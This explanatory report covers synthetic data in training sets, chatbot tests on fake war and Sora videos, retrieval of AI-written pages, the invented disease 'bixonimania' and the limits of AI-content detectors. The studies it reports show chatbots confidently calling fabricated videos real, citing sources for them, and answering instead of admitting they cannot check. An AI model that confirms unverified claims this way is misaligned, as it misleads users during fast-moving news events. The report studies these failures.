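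Moroianu and colleagues got their best results by training a classifier first on the synthetic X-rays and then only on the real ones. It reached 0.798 on X-rays from the original hospital, compared with 0.770 when the two kinds were mixed, and 0.726 instead of 0.696 on the NIH collection. An engineer can train in this order only if the synthetic images are still labelled as synthetic. If those 565,000 X-rays were in a hospital archive without that label, the engineer would have to train on the mixture.

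By testing on real images, the researchers could also see when adding more synthetic ones stopped helping. The satellite model gained almost nothing more once generated images outnumbered real ones by three to one, and the benefit to the X-ray classifiers levelled off at about 300,000 synthetic images. Judging the images by eye would have been less reliable. Ye and colleagues made a second set of images by also giving their generator written captions, and asked 16 researchers and remote-sensing experts to compare 20 pairs. On average, the reviewers found the picture made with a caption more attractive in 11 pairs, but closer to real satellite imagery in fewer than seven. Training on the pictures made with captions gave precision 1.15 points lower than training on those made without. People who share the most attractive pictures could therefore be choosing bad training data, as could a developer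 who collects the top results from a search model that favours generated images.

### Real pictures with synthetic labels

A training set can be contaminated even if every picture in it is real. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained a vision-language model to write radiology reports from 9,781 real chest X-rays. At each generation they kept the X-rays (the inputs xᵢ in the training expression) but replaced the reports (the answers yᵢ) with ones the previous model had written.

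After four generations, the share of unique reports had fallen from 96.2% to 0.9%. The rate of false reassurance, in which a report lists no acute findings for an X-ray that shows a critical condition, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The X-rays still showed the disease, but the model had learned from reports whose text depended less and less on that evidence.

Some of the paper's other figures conflict. One passage reports that detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82% to 30%, but another reports that it rose from 34.2% to 95.2%. By the last generation, the model supposedly found a collapsed lung in 95.2% of images and also called 95.2% of them normal. The scoring may have counted phrases such as "no pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung) as findings. The general decline is still believable, because replacing all the answers at each generation is the harshest form of the recursive training that also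 makes image generators collapse. The experiment does not show that any hospital trains models this way.

### Asking a chatbot whether a video is real

Synthetic videos can also mislead a model that is already in use. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested this for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They used Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to make 20 videos of events that never happened, each based on a false claim that had already spread. Sora puts a visible watermark, a small logo that moves around the frame, on its videos. The testers used a free tool to make a copy of each video without the watermark.

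They uploaded both copies to three chatbots and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each. Each chatbot gave 40 answers about copies with the logo and 40 about copies without it. They counted an answer as a failure if the chatbot called the video real, denied that it was AI-generated or declined to decide.

| Chatbot | Failures without the logo | Failures with the logo |
| --- | --- | --- |
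| Grok | 38 of 40 (95%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| Gemini | 31 of 40 (78%) | 0 of 40 |

A chatbot can identify a video with the Sora logo as AI-generated if it can read the word "Sora" and knows what Sora is. Grok failed at the second step with one video, which it attributed to "Sora News", an outlet that does not exist. Without the logo, some answers falsely confirmed that a video was real. ChatGPT and Gemini both did so for a video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old, and cited news sources in support. ChatGPT warned in only 2.5% of tests that it could not detect AI-generated content, although an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to NewsGuard that it lacks this ability.

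Gemini's 31 failures in 40 answers would give a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 89% for its true failure rate if the answers were independent. Two answers about the same video are hardly independent, and if they always agreed, the effective sample would be 20 and the interval roughly 55% to 90%. The test is large enough to show that all three chatbots missed most videos of this kind and that the logo made a large difference. It is too small to rank Grok and ChatGPT, which were one answer apart, and the gap between Grok and Gemini is borderline. Gemini had no failures with the logo, but its true failure rate there could still be as high as 9%.

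All 20 videos came from one generator, and the companies have released newer models since January 2026. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* presumes the testers used Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. It adds that right-clicking to save a Sora video removes its signed record of origin. A chatbot that always said it could not tell would also have failed every prompt, though that answer is better for a user than a confident wrong answer.

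Chatbots did much better, and surprisingly well, in a later test by the same company. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026), the American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. A chatbot can look up a claim that is already in words, as these were, but to check a video it must first work out what the video is supposed to show. The two tests also used different claims and were months apart, which may account for some of the gap.

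### Footage from the Iran war

This weakness matters more during wars, when many people want news before anyone has checked it. After American strikes on Iran in early 2026, fabricated videos showed a sinking aircraft carrier, a bombed nuclear plant and a burning skyscraper in Dubai. Mother Jones (2026) reported that Grok had been misidentifying AI-generated content as real, but did not give Grok's specific answers.

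From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, put a neutral question about each claim they were checking to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models, just before publishing their own article. In five months they identified 39 major errors in the answers. Grok and one Gemini model treated a fake picture of an Iranian children's funeral as real, and ChatGPT, Grok and another Gemini model did the same with a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant.

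In other cases, chatbots assigned the wrong place or date to real footage. Grok identified a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia as a fire in Tel Aviv during Iran's missile attacks, and a fire in Glasgow as a missile strike on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also placed the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv, and gave a street name and a date in 2024. A perfect detector of AI-generated video would not have prevented these mistakes, because it would not check where or when the clips were filmed.

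Full Fact also found the opposite error, when Gemini 3.1 Pro classed real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. The model did so again after Full Fact had published its article. Only the caption circulating with the footage was false, and Full Fact does not specify whether it concerned the war. This is the only clear case of its kind on the list, so there is much less evidence that chatbots reject genuine war footage than that they accept fakes.

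Full Fact did not publish how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors do not give an error rate. OpenAI pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files, so a model may sometimes have answered without access to them. Google replied that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims on a retest. By then Full Fact's articles were online, and several of the models it tested had cited them in corrected answers. A later success may therefore show that a model can find a fact-check, which does not help in the first hours after a clip appears.

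### What a stricter threshold costs

NewsGuard did not mention any real videos in its test, so a chatbot that called every clip AI-generated would have scored perfectly. That chatbot would also have mislabelled a Tarnbridge resident's footage of a real flood.

Suppose the council adds a detector to its traffic-control program. The detector gives each clip a score from 0 to 100. Real clips average 40 and synthetic ones average 60, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The program rejects any clip that scores at or above a threshold, so lowering the threshold makes it stricter. Out of 1,000 clips, 100 are synthetic.

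| Threshold | Synthetic clips accepted, of 100 | Real clips rejected, of 900 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | 84 | 1 |
| 60 | 50 | 20 |
| 50 | 16 | 143 |
| 40 | 2 | 450 |

Some real clips, perhaps dark or heavily compressed, score higher than some synthetic ones. Lowering the council's threshold within that overlap catches more fakes but also rejects more real clips. At a threshold of 50, the detector classifies about 84% of each group correctly, but 143 of the 227 clips it rejects are real because real clips are much more common.

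The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. The total cost is lowest if the program rejects a clip only when its score is more probable for a synthetic clip than for a real one by a factor of at least

(cost of rejecting a real clip × share of real clips) / (cost of accepting a synthetic clip × share of synthetic clips)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the factor is 9, so the threshold is 61. But accepting a fake closes a dry street for an hour, while rejecting a real clip may let someone drive into deep water. If the council counts the second mistake as nine times worse, the factor becomes 81 and the threshold rises to 72. The program will then accept about 88 of the 100 synthetic clips, which is a sensible choice given the danger of rejecting a real one.

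To reduce both errors at once, the council needs a better way than the score to tell real clips from synthetic ones. The river gauge would work for Mill Street. For a burning building in a city under attack, there may be nothing comparable for hours. Better generators make the problem harder because they move the scores of synthetic clips closer to those of real ones, so every threshold leads to more errors.

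## What happens when a system retrieves synthetic sources to answer a question?

The council's traffic program evaluates one clip at a time, but a chatbot that looks things up usually reads several pages before it answers. This should be safer, because true pages can contradict a false one. How much safer depends on how many true pages exist and which pages the search step picks.

### From question to answer

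Suppose a Tarnbridge resident asks a chatbot whether Mill Street flooded last Tuesday. The model's training ended months ago, so its parameters hold nothing about that day. A system that uses retrieval-augmented generation first turns her question into a search query, such as "Mill Street Tarnbridge flood Tuesday". A search program compares the query with an index of pages that a crawler copied earlier, often split into short passages called chunks. A ranker scores the chunks for relevance, and the system puts the best few, perhaps ten, next to the question in the model's context window, the text the model can draw on as it writes. The model then writes an answer, usually with links to the pages it used.

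In symbols, the model gives each possible answer a probability

p(answer | question, d₁, …, d₁₀; θ)

where d₁ to d₁₀ are the fetched chunks and θ stands for the parameters. Training changes θ, which takes months and happens rarely. Retrieval changes only the documents, so a false page can alter the answer as soon as it enters the index. A correction can work just as quickly.

A single page also carries far more weight in retrieval than in training. A false report that is one of a million training documents could be one of only ten chunks retrieved to answer a question.

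Deployed systems already retrieve synthetic pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and ran the cited pages through a detector, which classed about 16% as AI-generated. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, found a higher share among pages that ChatGPT cited, 38.9% in January 2026 and 42.7% in June.

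The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Most of Druck and Smith's questions asked for the best product, business or place, and companies have an obvious reason to publish lists of recommendations in bulk. On their more general questions, the June share was 27.5%. Druck and Smith also used a different detector and counted pages that it labelled a mixture of human and AI writing. Neither count measures how many of the cited pages were false.

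### When synthetic pages fill the pool

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) studied how such pages spread from a collection into answers. They took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO and collected ten web pages for each through Google Search. GPT-5-nano, a small model, then wrote 20 synthetic articles per question, each based on a random combination of those ten pages. The researchers added one article per question in each of 20 rounds, raising the contamination share from zero to two-thirds.

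In every round, a ranker chose ten pages for each question, and GPT-5-nano wrote an answer from them. The researchers compared two rankers. One was BM25, a standard formula that scores a page by how many of the question's words it contains, giving rare words extra weight. The other was GPT-5-nano itself, which ranked pages by meaning.

| Contamination share | Exposure share, keyword ranker | Exposure share, model ranker | Correct answers, keyword ranker | Correct answers, model ranker |
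| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

At both 50% and 67% contamination, the pages that the keyword ranker retrieved had roughly twice the odds of being synthetic as pages in the pool it searched. Source bias may have contributed, but the researchers had also told the generator to write like a search-optimisation specialist and to include rare keywords from the original pages. The ranker's formula rewards rare keywords, so it would favour such pages even if people had written them.

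Accuracy hardly changed, although four-fifths of the fetched pages were synthetic by the end. GPT-5-mini, a larger model, compared each page with the known answer and judged 66.8% of the synthetic articles correct, against 51.7% of the pages they came from. Each original page had about an even chance of containing the answer, so an article that merged several of them was more likely to contain it than any one page.

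That advantage did little for the final answers, probably because the answering model does the same merging when it reads the original pages. GPT-5-nano answered 68% of the questions correctly when it read the ten original pages, and 66.8% when it read the articles it had written from them.

But the answers had weaker support than they appeared to. A user who saw ten citations might take them for ten separate sources, even though eight were synthetic articles that all came from the same ten original pages. If those pages shared a mistake, the articles would tend to repeat it.

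### When the pages are deliberately false

Yu and colleagues ran the experiment again with articles designed to mislead. GPT-5-nano wrote an engaging draft without seeing the original pages, and then replaced names and numbers in it with plausible but wrong ones. (GPT-5-mini still judged 38% of these articles correct, so the replacements often missed the fact that mattered.)

False articles never made up more than 0.1% of the pages the model ranker chose. Under the keyword ranker, they made up 24% when half of the pool was false and 19% when two-thirds of it was. Even then, at most 0.5% of the answering model's citations went to false articles.

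Relevance may explain part of the model ranker's success, which the paper presents as detection of low-quality pages. The first set of synthetic articles drew on pages that Google had already ranked highly for the question, and the false set did not. A ranker could have placed the false articles last because they were less relevant, without detecting any error. Someone who fabricates a report about Mill Street would make it relevant, so a ranker that relies on relevance might not place it last.

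The ranker could also avoid the false articles entirely, however many the researchers added, because each question came with ten original pages and there were only ten places to fill.

Accuracy with the keyword ranker fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, which the paper attributes to the false pages. The drop could be mostly noise, because accuracy with the model ranker also varied between 66.6% and 69.0%, even though almost no false pages reached the answering model in any round.

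In both experiments, GPT-5-nano wrote the articles, ranked them and answered the questions, and GPT-5-mini, a model from the same family, marked the results. The researchers chose a stronger model as judge to reduce the risk that it would favour its own output, and they gave it reference answers that people had validated. It could still have scored text from a related model too generously. The exposure shares under the keyword ranker are the most reliable figures, because they depend only on counting words and pages.

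### Answers that become sources

In that experiment, nobody published the chatbot's answers. Druck and Smith studied what happens when people publish such answers and the chatbot later finds them. They had a model answer a question ten times from real web pages, expand one or more of the answers into online articles, and then answer again with those articles among its sources. They ran 1,528 simulations on 1,019 questions, and 79.6% of the simulations ended with ten answers essentially the same.

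For questions that compare things, such as products or restaurants, they counted the answers as collapsed if all ten named exactly the same ones. For more general questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, they had GPT-5.2 compare a sample of answer pairs, and counted the answers as collapsed if the two answers in every pair paraphrased each other. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 Chat's answers collapsed before any self-written article was added and at the end.

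| How self-written articles entered | 101 comparison questions | 57 general questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They replaced every source in each round | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| One replaced an original source in each round | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| One joined a searchable pool in each round | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |

The last design is the most realistic because the original pages stay available and the new articles compete with them. In tests with the second design, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 collapsed on 69% to 98% of questions, depending on the model and question type.

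The process resembles the loss of Chapel Lane from the flood reports, but happens much faster because each sample is tiny. When Druck and Smith asked GPT-5.2 who the best streamers on the video site Twitch were, xQc appeared in half of the first ten answers. An article based on any one answer either includes him or leaves him out, and later answers tend to follow the article. By the fifth round, every answer included xQc and none included Ninja, a streamer who had appeared often at first. In nine repeat runs of the same question, different streamers remained each time.

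After one self-written article replaced an original source, 22.8% of the comparison questions had collapsed, compared with 28.7% when the researchers replaced every source at once.

The models relied heavily on their own articles. Early in the second design, they cited 38.9% of the self-written articles available to them, 9.4% of the original pages that a detector classed as AI-generated and 7.4% of the human-written ones. The self-written articles also answered the question more directly. When Druck and Smith compared only pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the gap narrowed to 38.2% against 13.3%. Either the models favour their own writing, or their articles have some other quality that the scores did not capture. A chatbot may therefore treat another company's AI text quite differently, which the study did not test.

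Ten answers can also agree by chance, so the results need to be compared with simulations in which the sources stay unchanged. Druck and Smith report that answers did not collapse when they added none of the system's own articles, but they describe this control only briefly and give no figures for it. About 8% of all the simulations met the definition of collapse at the start, and 79.6% did at the end. Chance agreement at the starting rate cannot account for the final figure, but a full control would show how much the answers drift without any new articles.

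Druck and Smith work for Graphite, the marketing agency that also counted AI-written articles online. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* notes that the firm advises companies on their visibility in AI search and that the study has not been peer-reviewed. The simulations also left out anything people might publish in the meantime, which could restore variety.

The study excluded factual questions, because a question with one right answer should get the same answer all ten times. Its results therefore show a loss of variety. A chatbot that always names the same streamers has not made a false statement, and the experiment did not test whether a chatbot that retrieves its own output would come to report a flood that never happened.

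### Before and after a fact-check

Full Fact's reporters found that deployed chatbots accepted fake pictures from the Iran war as real. After publishing an article on each claim, they asked the chatbots the same question again. This is a rough test of retrieval, since little besides the available sources should have changed in between.

Of the 39 major errors that Full Fact listed, 33 came before it published its article on the claim and six came after. Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model had treated a fake picture of a broken cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real, but all three corrected their answers once the article was online. Grok also corrected its answer about a fake picture of burning Jewish charity ambulances, and a Gemini model withdrew its claim that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. Both new answers referred to Full Fact's articles.

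One new page can evidently be enough to correct an answer, but not always. Two Gemini models still labelled an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II Moon mission. Grok dropped a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but its answer then included the false claim that he was not the mayor.

The counts exaggerate the effect of publication if the reporters searched less thoroughly for errors the second time. Chatbots also vary their answers between attempts, so some answers would have changed anyway. A better test would repeat each question several times before and after publication, and include claims about which Full Fact published nothing. OpenAI objected that the reporters had used its developer interface, which differs from the ChatGPT most people use.

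Most of the errors concerned pictures and video, and the list rarely shows which pages a model had read. One exception began with a reporter asking about a false claim that Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities. A Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports, but it falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. Full Fact does not specify whether people or programs wrote the articles.

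### A disease that nobody has

The clearest case of planted sources is an invented disease. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up "bixonimania", a darkening of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They published two blog posts about it on public websites, along with two preprints, which are papers that no reviewer has checked.

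In Scientific American's interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, the researcher describes the clues she left for human readers of her fake paper. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the paper listed funding from the Lord of the Rings, and its methods section stated that the entire paper was made up.

Chatbots were describing the invented disease as real within weeks. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which relays a report in *Nature*, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024. Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit.

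The dates suggest that at least one of these answers, Copilot's, came from a web search. To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026) dates the reply to 13 April, and Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* dates the first preprint to 26 April. If both dates are right, Copilot's information about the disease could have come only from the blog posts, which were about a month old. Search indexes ordinarily pick up new pages within a month, but that would be very quick for a training run. Osmanovic Thunström points to training data as well as live web access, and nobody has separated their effects.

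Retrieval could also explain why the clues did not help. A system that fetches chunks of text may retrieve a paragraph on symptoms without the statement that the paper is made up. The Tarnbridge video lost its "Planning exercise, no real event" caption in much the same way.

Human readers missed the clues too. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes, described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition. The journal Cureus retracted the study in March 2026 because of three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), records that the authors disagree. For 16 months, anyone who searched for the disease could find a peer-reviewed paper that seemed to confirm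 it independently, although the paper's only basis for the claim was the hoax. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this paper made chatbots more confident, but she gives no measurements.

How much a chatbot relied on the hoax depended on the question. When the question described only the symptoms, the chatbot went through conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions first, and reached bixonimania after ruling those out. Many genuine pages discuss red eyelids, but the team had written every page about "bixonimania", so the exposure share for that word was 100% whatever ranker the system used.

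Chatbots became less likely to present the disease as real once people wrote about the hoax. By spring 2026, according to Straight Arrow News, ChatGPT described the disease as probably made up or fringe, but Perplexity still described it as emerging.

### Why new events are the weak point

A real event is in a similar position for its first few hours. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention the term "data void" for a subject on which a search finds few or no authoritative sources. Almost any page can then reach the top of the results because it has so little competition.

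Suppose the index holds the same 12 pages about Tuesday in Tarnbridge as before, three genuine and nine repeating the false video. If the chatbot fetches ten of them, at least seven will be false, even if the ranker puts every genuine page first, because only three are genuine. The model ranker that excluded nearly all the false articles in Yu and colleagues' study could do no better here.

Fetching fewer pages helps only if the ranker can tell which ones are genuine. If it cannot, and picks three of the 12 at random, the chance that all three are false is

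(9/12) × (8/11) × (7/10) ≈ 38%

Once there are 27 genuine pages and still only nine false ones, the chance falls to about 1%. The risk is lower still for a question about how often Mill Street floods, because there are a thousand genuine older pages. A random choice of ten pages would include at least one of the nine false ones less than a tenth of the time.

Anyone can write a false report about Tuesday at once, but a genuine one takes time because someone first has to go and look, or read the gauge. If the flood never happened, there may be almost no genuine pages, since few people publish an article to say that a street was dry. The gauge reading is online, but it doesn't mention Mill Street, so a search for the street may not find it. The first page to contradict the video directly could be a fact-check, and in Full Fact's tests, fact-checks appeared after the chatbots had answered.

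The shortage gets worse when reliable sites block AI crawlers. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite a study in which reputable news sites did this more often than sites that carried misinformation. A local newspaper could report that Mill Street was dry, and the chatbot might be unable to read the report. The chatbot could reply that it found no reliable source, but earlier audits that Allaham and Diakopoulos review found that chatbots often answered questions they could not answer accurately instead of declining.

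If the chatbot tells the resident that Mill Street flooded and she posts its answer, the index will contain a tenth false page about Tuesday. The chatbot will have written that page itself, and in Druck and Smith's simulations, models cited their own writing more than any other kind of source. No one has yet tested whether they would favour it as strongly on a question of fact.

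## Can synthetic items be identified by content or by a record of origin?

A search company could keep the chatbot's answer about Mill Street out of its index if it knew a chatbot had written it. The company can run a detector on the text or look for a mark that the generator left, such as a watermark or signed metadata. A detector can assess any item, but it makes more mistakes on unfamiliar material. A mark is much stronger evidence, but many synthetic items never had one or lost it when they were copied.

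### The best any detector can do

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the council's trade-off between missing fakes and rejecting real clips at every threshold. It plots the true-positive rate, the share of synthetic items that the detector flags, against the false-positive rate, the share of real items that it flags by mistake. At one threshold, the council flags 50% of fakes and 2% of real clips. At another, it flags 84% of fakes and 16% of real clips.

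Researchers compared the X-ray classifiers by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect detector. The council's detector has an AUROC of about 0.92.

Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on this area for any detector. At a given threshold, the detector flags a certain set of items. The probabilities that the human and machine distributions give to that set can differ by at most the total variation distance, TV. Therefore

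TPR ≤ FPR + TV

The ROC curve has to stay below a line that starts at a height of TV, rises to 1 and stays there. The area under that line is

1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV between real and synthetic items | Largest possible area | Most fakes caught at 1% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of real and synthetic data is 0.1, even the best possible detector does only slightly better than guessing. For a detector to catch 90% of synthetic items while wrongly flagging only 1% of real ones, the TV must be at least 0.89, which means the two distributions overlap very little.

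Sadasivan and colleagues expect the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text to shrink as language models improve. They tested this on four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by sorting tokens into five groups and comparing the sequences of groups in human text and model output. The distance was smaller for larger models, but grouping tokens can hide differences between texts, so the distance between the full texts may not have fallen in the same way. Developers also train chatbots to give useful answers in a consistent style, which does not require matching the full range of human writing, so a better chatbot could be just as easy to detect as a worse one.

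### Many posts from one account

The limit applies to detection from a single item. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector can often examine many items from one source, such as all the posts from one social media account.

Suppose 55% of a chatbot's posts about Tarnbridge give an exact time, compared with 45% of residents' posts, and the posts are otherwise alike. The total variation distance (TV) is 0.1, so a single post is weak evidence of who wrote it. But in 100 independent posts, a chatbot will give an exact time in about 55 and a resident in about 45, give or take about five in each case. Ranking accounts by this count gives an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, as good as the council's video detector. With 400 posts per account, the area is 0.998.

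Chakraborty and colleagues prove that this works whenever TV is above zero, but the number of items required grows in proportion to 1/TV². If TV halves, the council needs four times as many posts.

The two results are compatible. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the dispute, describes both and adds that paraphrasing can still make machine text hard to detect. The reply also does not help with a stranger's only clip of Mill Street, or with an account where a person writes some posts and a chatbot writes the rest.

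### Counting synthetic pages without identifying them

Web pages come from millions of writers, so an engineer usually can't pool them to decide who wrote each one. She can still estimate how many are synthetic. If a fraction π of the pages is synthetic, the detector will flag a fraction

r = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR

and rearranging this gives

π = (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If 24% of a million pages are synthetic and the detector is as weak as the exact-time test (TPR 55%, FPR 45%), it flags 47.4% of the pages. The formula then correctly estimates the synthetic share at 24%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point.

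The same detector is almost useless as a filter. Only 28% of the pages it flags are synthetic. If the engineer deletes every flagged page, she loses 45% of the human-written pages, and 21% of the remaining pages are still synthetic.

The estimate is sound only if she knows the detector's error rates. If she wrongly thought the false-positive rate was 46%, she would calculate a synthetic share of 16%, and collecting more pages would not reveal the mistake.

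Visokay and colleagues set the threshold of the Open Pangram detector to give 1% false alarms on human-written test texts, but it flagged 28.5% of bilingual web pages from before 2022. These false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered many of them. To check that the flagged pages were not early machine text, the researchers ran a commercial detector from the same developer on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

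They measured false alarms separately for different kinds of page, so they could allow for these errors in the total. Their 95% interval for the AI share of all pages in August 2026 is 22.9% to 24.4%. The interval doesn't account for the tendency of their two detectors to miss the same AI texts, which they say biases the estimate downwards.

Correcting the total does not make the classifications of individual pages more reliable. If a quarter of bilingual pages were synthetic and Open Pangram detected 72% of them, as it did on one English test collection, more than half of the bilingual pages it flagged would still be human-written.

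Bestvater and colleagues also warn against treating a detector's verdict on a single page as definitive. They ran Open Pangram and a commercial detector on 62,370 pages, and the two agreed on 96%. But both class most pages as human, and the agreement statistic implies that they would agree on about 90% by chance.

A detector's mistake about a single text can harm the person who wrote it. Visokay and colleagues mention that the Caine Prize for African Writing put its 2026 winner under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of the story as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and the review had not concluded when Visokay and colleagues wrote.

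### Scoring a whole collection

*SynthSentry* is designed to score a collection without classifying each document. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly phrases become rare, and how much predictability scores for each document differ across three small language models. Machine text is expected to have a narrower vocabulary, fewer rare phrases and smaller differences between the scores.

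If f is the list of these three measurements, the score is

√((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

where μ is their average in text known to be human, and Σ records how much they vary in such text, separately and together. A collection scores high if its measurements differ from μ by more than human text usually does.

So far the evidence comes from very small tests. The main one used repetitive text, written by hand from templates, as the contamination. Across 36 collections of 20 documents, the score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true contamination share, compared with 0.97 for vocabulary alone.

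False alarms are a particular risk with legal and clinical documents, which are naturally repetitive. A simple threshold meant to flag 5% of clean samples flagged 21% of those imitating legal, clinical and encyclopaedic text. Calibrating the threshold on separate clean documents reduced this to about 4%. The paper has not yet tested text from leading models or from repeated generations of training, or compared the score with existing detectors. It also assumes that nobody is trying to evade detection.

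### Text detectors on unfamiliar material

Published accuracy figures for text detectors are often excellent, but detectors can do worse on short or edited text. *MELD* (2026) reports a detector that catches 97.5% of AI text at a 1% false-alarm rate on its own validation set. On texts of up to 192 words, the stored threshold meant to give that 1% rate produced 5.5% false alarms. On AI text that experts had edited, the area under the curve was only 0.82. Many reviews, captions and social media posts are short, and people often edit what a chatbot gives them.

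Detectors can do much worse on a kind of text they haven't trained on. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to detect AI text in one collection and tested it on others. Among these collections, IntelLabs contains peer reviews, FAID contains academic writing, and MAGE and MIRAGE cover several kinds of text.

| Trained on | Tested on | Area under the curve | AI text caught at 1% false alarms |
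| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IntelLabs | IntelLabs | 1.000 | 99.9% |
| IntelLabs | MAGE | 0.533 | 3.4% |
| MAGE | MAGE | 0.982 | 80.1% |
| MAGE | FAID | 0.718 | 3.8% |
| MIRAGE | FAID | 0.920 | 4.2% |

The last row shows that a detector can have a high area and still fail in practice. Its area of 0.92 is as good as the council's, but it catches only 4.2% of AI text at a 1% false-alarm rate. In another test, Shen and colleagues found that detectors rated much of the human writing on unfamiliar topics as almost certainly machine-written. To avoid flagging those writers, a user has to set the threshold so high that nearly all AI text passes.

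Extra training on labelled examples of the new material helps. It raised accuracy on one unfamiliar part of FAID from 72.7% to 91.5%. However, someone has to know who wrote the examples in order to label them.

New generators cause a similar problem. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tested two classifiers on text from models absent from their training data. The first missed 23.3% of the text from GPT-5.2, and the second missed 3.4%. The order reversed with DeepSeek V3.2, where the first missed 0.8% and the second 3.5%. The test contained no human text, so low miss rates could partly reflect a tendency to flag all text as synthetic.

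If a detector's error rates change with topic and generator, an estimate for a whole collection based on last year's rates can also be wrong, even if it covers millions of pages.

### Images and video in circulation

A detector of synthetic images may partly learn to recognise file formats, because the real images in its training data are mostly JPEG files and the generated ones are mostly PNG files.

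In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoid this by not training on generated images. They use a model that represents images and phrases as lists of numbers in the same space. Subtracting the numbers for "a real image" from those for "an AI-generated image" gives a direction, and images further along it are more likely to be synthetic. Their full method, SaySee, uses many pairs of phrases and corrects for the effects of format and subject, measured on real images.

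Across eight sets of images from recent generators, SaySee had an average area under the curve of 0.963, compared with at most 0.900 for existing detectors. The simple version's performance depended heavily on the underlying model. Over all 24 test sets, its area was 0.957 with a newer model but only 0.557 with the older CLIP, which is barely better than guessing.

Detectors do much worse on images that have deceived people online. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated publicly. Each had documented evidence of AI use, such as a fact-check, the creator's disclosure or the original photograph. They added 638 real photographs of similar subjects and tested 24 detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of AI images caught and the share of real photographs accepted, so random guessing scores 50%.

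| Detectors | AI images caught | Real photographs flagged | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten visual detectors, average | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Six multimodal models specialised in forgeries, average | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| Eight general-purpose multimodal models, average | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best single model | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |

One visual detector averaged 95.0% balanced accuracy on eight earlier image collections but 60.6% on this one. Some images in this collection are real photographs with small edits, and others were compressed or resized when shared. In one, someone had erased two parked vehicles from a photograph submitted as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. None of the 24 detectors correctly classified both the original and the edited version.

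General-purpose models also use clues outside the picture. When cropping removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, and text describing the supposed event from 12 posts, the share these models detected fell by an average of 45 percentage points. Some of the images or fact-checks may also have been in the models' training data. Their scores could therefore overstate how well they would detect a new synthetic clip with no caption.

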